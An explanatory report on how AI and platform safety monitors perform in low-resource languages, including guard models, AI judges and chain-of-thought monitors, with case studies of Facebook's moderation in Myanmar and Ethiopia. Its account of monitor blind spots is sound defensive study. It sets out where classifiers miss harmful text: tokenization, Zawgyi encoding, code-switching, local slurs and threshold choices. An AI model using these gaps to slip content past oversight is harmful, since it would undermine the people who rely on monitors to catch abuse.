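# Safety monitors in low-resource languages and the limits of classifier-based AI oversight

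## How safety monitors work and why language matters to them

A safety monitor is an automated system that scans what users or an AI model produce and flags what may be harmful. Social media companies use monitors to check posts and comments, and AI developers use them to check people's questions to a chatbot and its answers. There is far too much of this text for people to read, so the monitors largely determine which small part people review.

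Companies offer these services in a hundred languages or more, but developers have built and tested the monitors mainly in English. In many other languages, monitors miss more harmful text, flag more harmless text, or both. The problem tends to be worst in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training, even if many people speak them. Often nobody has measured the error rates.

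### From text to score to action

Most monitors are classifiers, which are models that give a text a score or a label, such as safe or unsafe. To build one, a developer usually takes a language model already trained on a lot of text and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples that people have marked as harmful or harmless. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023), a primer for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, illustrates this with a spam filter. A handful of labelled emails can be enough because the underlying model already represents similar phrases as similar, so the filter can catch spam worded differently from the examples.

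Once the classifier is running, it gives each new message a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator must pick a threshold and decide what to do when a score exceeds it: delete the post, hold back the chatbot's answer, or pass the message to a human reviewer. An operator can also set two thresholds, a high one for automatic removal and a lower one for review.

Two kinds of monitor are specific to the chatbot era. A guard model is a classifier that screens an AI model's prompts and responses. An AI judge, also called "LLM-as-a-judge", is a general language model with written instructions to grade or flag text. AI judges are appealing largely because an operator can change their rules by rewriting a paragraph, whereas a classifier would need new labelled examples.

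A monitor on a social network reads posts, while a monitor on an AI model can check the prompt, the response, the model's written reasoning or its internal states. A monitor on the prompt can stop a request before the model answers it. A monitor on the response can catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this chain of thought for plans that the answer leaves out. While it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers, called its internal states or activations, and an activation probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. The probe still depends on language, because the states come from text in some language and the developer has to train the probe on labelled examples, usually in English.

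Classifier-based control means keeping a platform or an AI model within its rules by acting on the output of monitors like these. Safety training instead changes what the model itself writes, for instance by teaching it to decline harmful requests. Developers normally use both. Much of the research on language and AI safety measures how models behave after safety training, so it provides only indirect evidence about monitors.

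### What the error rates mean

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages in language X, of which 100 are harmful. The operator has set the monitor's threshold on English data, where it catches 90% of harmful messages. At the same threshold in X, the monitor catches 45% of harmful messages and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the operator lowers the threshold for X until the monitor catches 80% of harmful messages, the monitor also flags 8% of harmless ones.

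| Invented example, language X | Threshold set on English | Lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged, of 100 | 45 | 80 |
| Harmless messages flagged, of 999,900 | about 1,000 | 79,992 |
| Recall | 45% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 8% |
| Precision | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| F1 | 0.08 | 0.002 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that a monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and here it falls to about one in a thousand, with 80 true alarms and 79,992 false ones. At thirty seconds a message, reviewing them all takes about 667 hours, compared with fewer than nine hours at the old threshold. If the operator instead deletes flagged messages automatically, it removes almost 80,000 harmless messages and catches 35 more harmful ones than at the old threshold.

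F1 combines precision and recall into a single score from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The formula pulls F1 towards the lower of precision and recall, so F1 is low here despite 80% recall. But F1 also depends heavily on how common harmful items are in the test. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages, the same monitor at the same lowered threshold flags 80 of the harmful messages and 8 of the harmless ones, so precision is 91% and F1 is 0.85. A high F1 on a balanced test set therefore doesn't show that a monitor would be usable on real traffic.

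AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It equals the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Using only the two thresholds in the table and straight lines between the points, the area for language X is about 0.88. That score looks respectable even though the monitor overwhelms its reviewers with flagged items.

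AUROC is still useful because it distinguishes two faults that otherwise look alike. In the first, all messages in X, harmful and harmless, score a little lower than they would in English. The ranking is intact, so a separate threshold for X fully corrects the fault. In the second, harmful and harmless messages in X are mixed together in the ranking, and no threshold helps much. Telling the two apart requires labelled messages in X, which low-resource languages tend to lack.

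### What counts as a low-resource language

Researchers usually classify how well-resourced a language is by its share of the web, estimated from statistics that the organisation Common Crawl publishes on its archive of web pages. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) uses cut-offs that are now common. A high-resource language has over 1% of the archive, a medium-resource language 0.1% to 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023) adds a separate class for languages below 0.01%.

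A language's share of web pages does not track its number of speakers. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well language models command 30 languages, lists both figures. English has 41% of the pages in the 2026 crawl it used. Tamil, with about 85 million speakers, has 0.049%, the same share as Basque, which has about 750,000 speakers. Tagalog has some 80 million speakers and 0.010% of the pages, a smaller share than Icelandic, because the Philippine web is largely in English.

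The shares are rough. Software assigns each page to a language, and Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. Nicholas and Bhatia point out that the problem is circular, because detectors work badly where there is little text to train them on. In the 2020 research that the primer cites, detectors had the label wrong around 95% of the time for many low-resource languages. A language's class can also depend on the corpus. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) applies the same cut-offs to another web corpus, CulturaX, and classes Arabic as high-resource. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses Common Crawl and classes Arabic as medium-resource, while Bengali appears as medium in one list and low in another. The label is therefore fairly arbitrary near the cut-offs but reliable at the extremes, with Burmese and Swahili low-resource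 on either corpus.

A language's share of web text also doesn't measure how much labelled data it has, and a classifier needs both. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) finds that most African languages lack both labelled datasets and large collections of web text.

### Why performance drops

The first cause is a shortage of text. *Parallel Tokenizers* (2025) reports 10.7 gigabytes of Wikipedia text in English, 18 megabytes in Amharic and 1.1 megabytes in Tigrinya. The available text also comes from a narrow range of sources. Nicholas and Bhatia list Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) adds state media, which supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, a large web corpus, 6.8% of the Khmer pages and 6.5% of the Amharic pages. A developer who wants to detect threats in Amharic comments therefore starts with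 a model trained on little Amharic that resembles comments.

Next comes the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before the model processes it. The pieces may be words, parts of words or single characters. Developers choose the vocabulary largely by frequency in the training text, most of which is English. A multilingual model may then have an entry for an obscure English word like "riposte", as Nicholas and Bhatia note, and none for the ordinary Spanish "escritorio" (desk), while in Tigrinya a whole character can be missing. (Burmese had a related problem at an earlier step, since much of it long circulated in an encoding that standard software misread.)

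A tokenizer splits words that are not in its vocabulary into fragments. Burkert and colleagues counted how many tokens each language needs per character, relative to English. European languages close to English need about 1.1 times as many. Khmer and Tigrinya need 2.2 and 3.4 times as many with Google's tokenizer, and 10 to 13 times as many with those of Mistral and NVIDIA. The ratio measures token use rather than understanding, so a high ratio does not prove a high error rate. But it means that the model has to assemble words from pieces that carry little meaning, and that a monitor with a fixed budget can process less text.

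Labels are a separate difficulty. Where nobody has marked examples in the language, a developer can machine-translate English ones and train on those. The translation may be wrong, and even when it is right it often does not read like anything a native speaker would write. It can also change the very property that the label records. Kanepajs and colleagues translated harmful prompts into Latvian by machine and looked by hand at the 19 that AI models had gone on to answer. Two had become harmless in translation, though the label still called them harmful. (The rate over the full set may well be lower, since a prompt that has lost its harm is more likely to get an answer.)

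Tests have the same weakness. A monitor can do well on a test made of translated English and badly on what people actually post. A natively written test, which speakers compose in the language itself, avoids this problem, but it costs more and requires people who know the place as well as the language. Operators can also use translation when running a monitor. In translate-then-classify, they machine-translate each message into English and run an English classifier on the result. They don't have to collect labels in the original language, but every decision depends on the translation.

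Some harmful meanings are local, so a monitor can miss them even when the translation is accurate, which lowers its recall. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of "uso", the Basque word for dove, which can also be an emasculating insult. A model that equates it with the English "dove", with its associations of peace, could miss it in a call for violence. In Assam, in north-east India, "Bangladeshi Muslim" works as coded hate speech because it casts local Muslims as foreigners, though the phrase is neutral in most other places. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) mentions "banana", a slur in South-East Asia for people of Asian descent who have supposedly taken on Western ways.

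Classifiers can also flag harmless text. Google researchers found that Perspective, a classifier for toxic comments, flagged Italian tweets containing "sfiga" (roughly, "bad luck"). The training data had only three examples with that string, and two of them were labeled hate speech because they contained "sfigati" ("losers"). English training data would have had thousands of examples, but with only three, the classifier can learn a coincidence as a rule.

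People switch languages in the middle of a sentence, and many Arabic speakers type Arabic in Latin letters. Safety tests mostly use one language at a time in its standard script. As Yong and colleagues argue, this leaves out much of how people write, and safeguards that work on standard text can be weaker on other text.

### What carries over from English

Monitors can still be useful in languages without labelled data because of cross-lingual transfer, the ability of a model trained on a task in one language to do it in another. This ability depends on training a single model on many languages at once.

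Nicholas and Bhatia illustrate cross-lingual transfer with a researcher who wants to find Hindi tweets about cold weather. If a model is trained only on Hindi, "thaand" (cold) may never appear near "shaal" (shawl) in its training data. A multilingual model's training data has "thaand" near "cold", "cold" near "shawl", and "shawl" near "shaal", so the model learns to represent the two Hindi words as related. The same mechanism helps a safety monitor work across languages. Fine-tuning on English threats teaches the classifier which region of the model's internal map contains threats. If Hindi threats are in the same region, the classifier flags them without needing any labeled Hindi examples.

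Multilingual models transfer what they learn from one language to another only some of the time. In 2023, the standard models were ones like Google's mBERT, whose training data held 15.5 gigabytes of English and as little as 10 megabytes of Yoruba. Transfer was strongest into languages that resemble a well-supplied one. Among languages absent from its training, mBERT did better in Swiss German, which is close to German, than in Estonian, and better in Estonian than in Uyghur. Each added language also left the model less room for the peculiarities of the others. Nicholas and Bhatia's 2023 primer cites research on hate speech in which multilingual models did no better than random guessing in some languages, which is unsurprising if local meaning transfers worst.

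Models have improved a great deal since then, and the pattern has weakened but persists. Burkert and colleagues had 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, translate English sentences into other languages and back. The quality of these round-trip translations correlated strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. Translations through low-resource languages were much worse, though the gap shrank with successive releases.

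Their other experiment is more worrying for anyone who plans to use a general model as an AI judge. Linguists wrote sentences that tested points of grammar absent from English, and the models had to say whether each sentence contained an error. Models that translated competently scored close to chance. The best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models erred more often by accepting bad sentences than by rejecting good ones. The linguists had chosen sentences that would be hard for language models, and the test covered grammar rather than harmful content, so the scores don't directly measure recall on threats or abuse. But the result weakens the common inference that a model that writes good Khmer can be trusted to judge it.

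Similarly, *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that training models to be safe in English only partly carried over to other languages. How well the training transfers may also depend on the behaviour. According to Yong and colleagues, training a model to produce less toxic text can transfer well, but training it to refuse harmful requests does not, and researchers cannot yet explain the difference.

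### How English-centred the research is

Researchers have to measure whether transfer is good enough in a given language. To find out who does this, Yong and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main venues for language research, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They read nearly 300 papers by hand, excluded the 28% unrelated to language model safety, and recorded which languages each remaining paper covered.

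In 2020, six papers dealt only with English and one went beyond it. In 2024, the numbers were 118 and 35. The share of papers that went beyond English was therefore no lower in 2024 (23%) than in 2020 (one in seven, from a tiny sample), though it was still low. The absolute gap grew from 5 papers to 83, which the review presents as a widening gap, but the whole field grew rapidly over the same period. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English.

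The review may understate the work on monitors in particular, because its search left out the big machine-learning conferences and would have missed, for example, a paper on hate speech in Amharic whose abstract never used the word "safety". It also covers nothing after 2024, though later writing gives little sign of a reversal. *Position: Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026) describes classifiers, content filters and refusal policies as still concentrated in English. It says other languages get translated datasets and fewer human raters, usually after English.

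The review documents two habits that make the gap harder to see. First, 50.6% of the papers that studied only English never named the language, so a reader could take their results as holding for language models in general. Every paper on another language named it. Second, papers mostly cover languages other than English many at a time. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, alongside about thirty other languages, which leaves little room to find out what is particular to Afrikaans. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier surveys, including the one by Yong and colleagues, for folding African languages into a generic "low-resource" category.

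Bulk testing encourages averaging, which can hide how poorly a model does in its worst language. Yong and colleagues took published harmlessness scores for four older models in ten languages and added a column for each model's worst language. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.6 out of 100, but scored 62.6 in Bengali. Google's PaLM-2 averaged 82.2, and its lowest score was 70.1. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3, scoring 94 in English and 18.4 in Bengali.

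## Myanmar: Facebook's moderation of Burmese from 2013 to 2026

Facebook's moderation of Burmese is among the best-documented real-world attempts to monitor a low-resource language, with published accounts from UN investigators, journalists, local groups and the company itself. Bad classifiers were only one of several causes of the failure they describe. In the early years, Facebook seems to have had hardly any classifiers for Burmese.

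### Millions of users and four reviewers

Myanmar came online within a few years. In early 2014 a SIM card cost about $200, more than the average household spent in a month. Two foreign operators entered the market that year, and the price fell to about $1.50. *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020) describes phones that came with the Facebook app installed and shop clerks who set up accounts for a small fee. By August 2017 Facebook had about 18 million active users in a country of 53 million. *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), found that Myanmar had as many Facebook users as internet users.

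Facebook hired its first reviewer for Burmese in 2013, according to Rio. Reuters' 2018 investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* found that it still had only one in 2014, a contractor in Dublin. By 2015 it had around four for 7.3 million active users, or about 1.8 million users each. The staff in Manila at first included no Burmese speakers, and one person who worked there told Reuters that reviewers would just answer that they didn't know the language.

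These reviewers worked through a queue of posts, most of which users had reported, rather than searching for hate speech themselves. Burmese speakers reported few posts, which Facebook's *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) attributes to the reporting tools, problems with displaying text and users' unfamiliarity with the rules. A hateful post could therefore stay up because nobody reported it, or because no reviewer who saw the report could read the post.

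### The campaign against the Rohingya

The Rohingya are a Muslim minority from northern Rakhine State whom Myanmar excludes from its official list of 135 "national races". When a Rohingya armed group attacked security forces in October 2016 and August 2017, the military responded with operations in which soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned hundreds of villages. More than 730,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

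Rio traces propaganda campaigns on Facebook by the military and Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organisation, back to 2012. Both had official pages with large followings, and also used fake accounts and pages that hid who ran them. Some of the military's hidden pages were entertainment pages that mixed propaganda with celebrity gossip. In September 2017 two chain messages spread through Facebook Messenger. One warned Buddhists that Muslims were planning a jihad on 11 September, and the other warned Muslims that nationalists would attack them on the same day. A classifier given either message alone would have been assessing text that resembled a warning from a worried friend. The stronger evidence of manipulation was that the two messages circulated in parallel, often from accounts that the recipients didn't know.

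In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar, spoke of the "determining role" of social media in the conflict, Time reported. The mission's report that August was more cautious. In passages quoted by Euronews (2018), it called the role of social media "significant", Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", and the company's response "slow and ineffective", "although improved in recent months". *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (Irving, 2018) notes that the mission, which found that genocide had taken place, counted widespread hate speech among the factors that had made the catastrophe predictable. The mission also regretted that Facebook would not provide data on how hate speech had spread.

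This claim is about a climate of opinion. Nobody has shown that particular posts caused particular attacks, as Rio, a severe critic of Facebook, concedes. BSR warned that Facebook's link to the violations "should not be overestimated", because the duty to protect people lay with the state. Facebook paid for BSR's assessment, though BSR kept editorial control, and the assessment was based on documents and interviews with about 60 people rather than on an audit of moderation decisions. Later evidence has strengthened the case that the campaigns mattered. In 2024 another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, reviewed 10,000 posts made on 43 Facebook pages in the second half of 2017 and concluded that coordinated hate campaigns were part of a wider strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya.

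Better classifiers would have fixed only some of this. On the day the mission's report came out, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages with almost 12 million followers, including those of the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing (Facebook, 2018). His official page had 1.3 million followers at the end of 2017 and his office's page had 2.7 million, so Facebook didn't need a classifier to find them, and whether to remove them was a policy decision. People in Myanmar told BSR that the content rules were mostly fine but that the company wasn't enforcing them. Amnesty International reached a similar conclusion in 2022, and a former employee told its researchers that the company hired dedicated moderation staff only for countries it considered important.

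Irving argues that removing accounts cannot be enough while Facebook's ranking algorithms promote posts that stir up anger and fear. Even a monitor that caught every instance of hate speech would not limit the spread of hostile posts that Facebook's rules allow.

### One word, two encodings

In May 2017 Facebook began removing posts that contained "kalar", a slur for Muslims of South Asian descent. The same syllables occur in *kalar pae* (chickpea) and *kalar htine* (chair), so Facebook also removed posts about food and furniture. Rio reports that the episode raised concern about crude keyword matching. Keyword filters do not account for context, and a Burmese speaker could have predicted these false positives.

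The way phones stored Burmese was another obstacle for a real classifier. Computers store text as numbers, and an encoding determines which numbers stand for which characters. Nearly every country uses the international standard, Unicode, but Su reported in 2018 that over 90% of phones in Myanmar used a local encoding called Zawgyi.

The Burmese word နေ, "sun", consists of the consonant *n* and a vowel sign written to its left. Unicode stores the consonant first, as code point 1014, and then the vowel, 1031. Zawgyi stores them in the order they appear on the screen, with 1031 before 1014. The two versions look identical on a phone with the matching font, but a classifier receives two different strings, as different as "on" and "no".

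A classifier that had learned a slur in one encoding could therefore miss it in the other. Zawgyi also allowed the characters of a word to be stored in several orders that looked the same on screen, as the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar (2016) pointed out, so two Zawgyi users could produce different sequences for one word. Burmese had few labelled examples to begin with, and these variants split them into smaller sets.

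Text can be made consistent by converting it all to Unicode before classification, but this requires detecting which posts are in Zawgyi. Software can't tell from the numbers alone, because the two systems use the same range. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* describes the solution, which builds on an open-source library from Google. Engineers trained a model on posts whose encoding they knew, and it estimates whether a sequence is more likely to be Zawgyi or Unicode. From about 2018, Facebook ran this detection step, and any conversion needed, before its classifiers. Short comments remained harder because they give the model less text to use.

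Conversion solved the spelling problem but added no labelled Burmese. It also did little for the country's other languages, such as Shan and Mon, which Zawgyi could not represent. According to Rio, Facebook still had no classifiers for the minority languages in 2020, so moderation in those languages depended entirely on user reports. The encoding had also made reporting harder, because people with Zawgyi phones could not properly read help pages written in Unicode.

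Machine translation could not solve this problem at the time. Reuters used Facebook's translation feature on a Burmese post from August 2017 that called for killing every "kalar" in Myanmar, and the feature returned "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." The mistranslation shows what an English classifier would have received if Facebook had translated posts before classifying them. It does not measure the performance of Facebook's own classifiers, because the company said it used a different system to detect hate speech.

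### Why 97.8% was not recall

In 2018 Facebook began publishing a proactive detection rate for Myanmar. Of the hate speech Facebook acted on, this is the share it found before any user reported it. The figures below come from Su, Warofka's *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), a Facebook policy director's interview with the news outlet Mizzima, and Frankel's *How Facebook Is Preparing for Myanmar’s 2020 Election* (2020).

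| Quarter | Items Facebook acted on as hate speech | Found before a user report |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | – | 13% |
| Q2 2018 | – | 52% |
| Q3 2018 | about 64,000 | 63% |
| Q4 2019 | about 50,000 | 85% |
| Q1 2020 | 51,000 | 83% |
| Q2 2020 | 280,000 | 97.8% |

The last column is a percentage of the content Facebook acted on, so it leaves out hateful posts that nobody found and cannot be read as recall. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook's own detection found about 40,000 items (63% of 64,000). That would be at most 40% of the hateful items if people in Myanmar posted 100,000 that quarter, and at most 4% if they posted a million, though the published rate would be 63% in both cases.

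The proactive rate also rises when users report less. In that quarter, about 24,000 of the items came from other routes, mainly user reports. If that number had halved, the rate would have been 77% with no improvement in detection. This matters in Myanmar because Facebook described user reporting there as low. Su credits the rise to both detection technology and people, so the rate doesn't measure software alone.

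Wrongful removals also count as successes in Facebook's figures. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, the number of items Facebook found by itself rose from about 42,000 to about 274,000. Better classifiers could explain the rise, as could a surge of hatred before the November election or a lower threshold that caught many harmless posts. The published numbers are consistent with all three. Some evidence suggests that errors were common. In June 2020, Rio called the accuracy of the Burmese classifiers "widely inadequate" and said that undue sanctions were a regular result. In late 2018, she had told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon, in *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, that moderation errors rose visibly in the third quarter of that year, the quarter for which Facebook announced the 63% figure.

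Their article also reports that Facebook took down the page of a news agency, Myanmar Pressphoto Agency, for nearly ten hours. This happened after the agency posted photographs of a rally where Wirathu, a nationalist monk banned from Facebook, had spoken. The agency's founder suspected that image recognition had detected Wirathu and banners of the commander-in-chief. If he was right, the takedown was a typical false positive, in which a monitor mistakes reporting about a hate figure for support.

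### A wrong label from fluent reviewers

By November 2018 Facebook had 99 reviewers for Myanmar, a large improvement on 2015. Rio calculated that this was one for every 202,000 users, compared with a global average of one for every 115,000. Even reviewers who speak the language can make mistakes, and those mistakes can end up in the classifier.

The *Myanmar bot* decision by the Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals against Facebook's moderation, concerned a post written in Burmese in April 2021, two months after the military coup. The post discussed ways to cut off the new regime's money. One sentence complained about China's treatment of Hong Kong, using a swear word together with "ta-yote", which can mean China or Chinese people. About half a million people saw the post and nobody reported it.

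Facebook's system had automatically picked a reshare of the post as a sample for classifier training. The reviewer who labelled it judged it to be hate speech against Chinese people, and Facebook deleted the reshare. An internal bot then found the original post and sent it for review. Two more reviewers agreed with the first, Facebook removed the post, and a fourth reviewer rejected the user's appeal. All four reviewers were on Facebook's Burmese team.

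The Oversight Board's two translators, who also spoke Burmese, had no doubt that the sentence referred to the Chinese state, and Facebook's rules allowed attacks on states. The reviewers had been following an unpublished instruction to treat the phrase as aimed at people unless the user made clear that it meant only the government. Such a default does less damage in English, which separates "China" from "the Chinese", than in a language with one word for both. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post and to mark it as harmless wherever it was used as training data. It also recommended that Facebook make its internal guidance available in the languages in which moderators review posts.

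People made the original error in policy and guidance, and it entered the training set as an example of hate speech. A classifier that reproduced the label perfectly would score well on Facebook's test data and still remove legitimate criticism of a government.

### The advertisement test of 2022

In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested for the opposite error, a failure to detect hate speech. It submitted eight examples of hate speech against the Rohingya, taken from a UN report, to Facebook as paid advertisements in Burmese. Facebook approved all eight, according to The Diplomat's *Facebook Fails to Detect Hate Speech Against Rohingya, Report Claims* (2022). The Associated Press' *‘Kill more’* (2022) reports that the group withdrew them before they could appear.

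Eight is a small number, but eight misses out of eight is still informative. If these had been a random sample of such material, a monitor that caught more than about 31% of it would have had less than a 5% chance of missing them all. They were not random, of course. Global Witness chose severe examples from a public UN document, which one would expect to be easier than average. The larger uncertainty is what the test measured. Facebook says that it checks an advertisement's text, images and targeting before approval, but advertisements may go through different classifiers and thresholds from ordinary posts. The test also included no harmless advertisements, so it gives no false positive rate. (Global Witness used the same method in Ethiopia later that year.)

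The result is consistent with the 97.8% rate that Facebook had reported two years earlier. If the eight texts had been ordinary posts that nobody reported, they would not have changed that rate.

### What happened to 232 posts

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) provides far more detailed evidence. From August 2025 to July 2026, the group searched for public posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok, using keywords for different protected groups, the platforms' recommendations and tips from other organisations. It kept a post only if international law would permit or require restricting it. Staff judged this using the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN test based on the context, the speaker, their intent, the content, its reach and the likelihood of harm. The group kept 612 posts, 232 of them from Facebook.

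The group watched each Facebook post for a month without intervening. In that time, 132 of them (57%) disappeared. The group then used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar to report the remaining 100, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One month of observation | 132 of 232 posts gone |
| 100 user reports | 3 accepted, 89 rejected, 8 never decided |
| Appeals against the rejections | 15% accepted, 76% rejected, 9% never decided |
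| End of the study | 84 of 232 posts (36%) still public |

Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 132 posts automation removed, because Facebook shows the same notice whether a classifier, a user report or the author has taken a post down. The news outlet DVB attributes all 132 to automated moderation in *Meta’s moderation shift leaves Myanmar nationalities exposed to online hate* (2026), but the study expressly says it cannot establish this.

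The 57% figure is also not an estimate of recall. The group could only follow posts it had found, so the sample excludes anything Facebook blocked at once or deleted within minutes. This omission makes Facebook look worse than it was, though posts deleted by their authors have the opposite effect. Because the sample contains no harmless posts, the study cannot measure wrongful removals, which had been half of the problem in earlier years.

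Facebook accepted only three reports. A low number was to be expected, because the posts had already stayed up for a month and Facebook may have reviewed and cleared some of them before. But Facebook later reversed about one in seven of its rejections, which suggests that its first decisions were not very careful. Most rejections of reports arrived exactly 96 or 120 hours after submission, and most rejections of appeals after exactly 156 hours, while acceptances came at irregular intervals. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may close reports automatically when they reach a deadline, though it acknowledges that batch processing could produce the same pattern. If Facebook does close reports this way, this part of the failure comes from limited capacity and has little to do with how accurately a classifier labels Burmese text.

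The content of the posts matters more for classifiers. Only 1% of the Facebook posts, two or three, called for or celebrated physical harm, and all of those were still online at the end. Slurs and mockery appeared in 75%, claims that a whole group was criminal or a security threat in 61%, fabricated stories in 22% and dehumanising language in 14%. Many posts fell into more than one category, and more than half targeted the Rohingya. The 1% is lower than the true share of what people post, because the group immediately reported the most dangerous posts, all of which were incitement, and left them out of the data. It says that including them would not have changed the order of the categories.

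A classifier trained to spot threats would therefore miss most of this material. Recognising it requires knowing which insults are used against which group and which rumours are false, and this kind of local knowledge transfers worst from English.

Meta, as Facebook's parent company has been called since 2021, may also have stopped looking for much of it. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated systems would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations to reduce mistaken removals. Worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, and the share Meta found before users reported it fell from 95% to between 66% and 74%. Human Rights Myanmar does not claim that the change caused what it observed, and it has no comparable sample from before 2025 with which to show that.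 Meta's 2026 move from human reviewers to language models further complicates the comparison. Neither the study nor DVB's report on it includes a reply from Meta.

The group also tried to measure whether ranking spread hateful posts further, but gave up because the platforms disclose too little. It noticed that the platforms recommended discriminatory content to new accounts soon after they searched for terms about protected groups.

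A post calling all Rohingya terrorists could have stayed up because the classifier scored it as harmless, because Meta had raised the threshold for acting, because a reviewer thought the rules allowed it, or because a report about it expired before anyone read it. Only the first is a classifier failure. To tell these causes apart, Meta would have to draw a random sample of Burmese posts, have Burmese speakers label them, and publish those labels alongside the classifier's scores and the action taken. It now publishes only global enforcement figures.

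## Ethiopia: classifiers missing during a civil war

In November 2020 Ethiopia's federal government went to war with the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), the party that governed the northern region of Tigray. The war lasted two years and killed roughly 600,000 people, according to Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*. When it began, the UN's report on Myanmar was already two years old. Facebook had millions of users in Ethiopia but was only starting to build detection of harmful posts in Amharic and Oromo, the country's two most widely spoken languages. (Oromo also goes by the names Afaan Oromo and Afan Oromo.)

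Much of what outsiders know about this comes from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who leaked internal documents in 2021.

### Which languages Facebook covered, and when

Rest of World's *Why Facebook keeps failing in Ethiopia* (2021), which draws on the leaked documents, reports that Facebook staff acknowledged in 2020 that the company could not moderate Amharic adequately. That June, employees reviewed the "signals" it used to find problematic content and found "significant gaps" in the most at-risk countries, especially Myanmar and Ethiopia. User reports did not fill the gaps. Ethiopia had the lowest completion rate for reports even among countries in Facebook's top risk tier. Staff attributed the low number of reports to confusing forms, limited digital literacy and a lack of local languages.

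In May 2021, before a national election, Facebook staff discussed measuring how common hate speech was in Ethiopia. One employee wrote that the company had no coverage there "due to lack of human review capacity". Without people to label a sample of posts, Facebook could not know how much hate speech there was or how much of it a classifier was missing.

Published counts of supported languages conflict, partly because they refer to different dates and different kinds of support. In late 2021 Facebook offered its service in 110 languages and could review posts in 70, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia*. The table below compares that article with Crisis Group's *What Facebook Does (and Doesn't) Have to Do with Ethiopia's Ethnic Violence* (2023) and Haugen's testimony to the US Senate, as cited in Chala's *From Detection to Counterspeech*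 (2026).

| Date | Coverage in Ethiopia | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | Work starts on detection in Amharic and Oromo | Crisis Group |
| May 2021 | No measurement of hate speech, for lack of reviewers | Rest of World |
| October 2021 | Hate-speech classifiers for two of the six most-spoken languages | Haugen, cited by Chala |
| Late 2021 | No classifiers for hate speech or misinformation | Council on Foreign Relations |
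| 2022 | Meta hires reviewers who know at least two Ethiopian languages | Crisis Group |
| April 2023 | Support for Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya | Crisis Group |

The two entries for late 2021 cannot both be right. The Council may have relied on a document that predated the classifiers or thought them too weak to count. Crisis Group takes the leaks to mean that Facebook's algorithm could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo. If Amharic and Oromo were the two languages Haugen meant, Facebook had no classifier for Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, in the first year of the war.

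Staffing figures are even less reliable. Crisis Group got its 2022 date from sources close to Meta, but it also cites a 2021 estimate by The Continent, a South African outlet, of one moderator for every 64,000 Ethiopians. That ratio would mean about 2,000 moderators if it covers the whole population, which is hard to believe, or about 100 if it covers only Ethiopia's 6 or 7 million Facebook users. The Council on Foreign Relations refers to five moderators, but they worked for two fact-checking partners.

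Facebook staff hoped to get around the language gap with network-based moderation, which looks for suspicious patterns in how accounts behave, so it does not require understanding the posts. They were keen to try it in Ethiopia and Myanmar because their classifiers were weaker there, though they did not know whether it worked on hate speech even in the United States. The Council describes the method as already in use in Ethiopia, but Meta told Rest of World in late 2021 that it had not yet used it to disrupt networks there.

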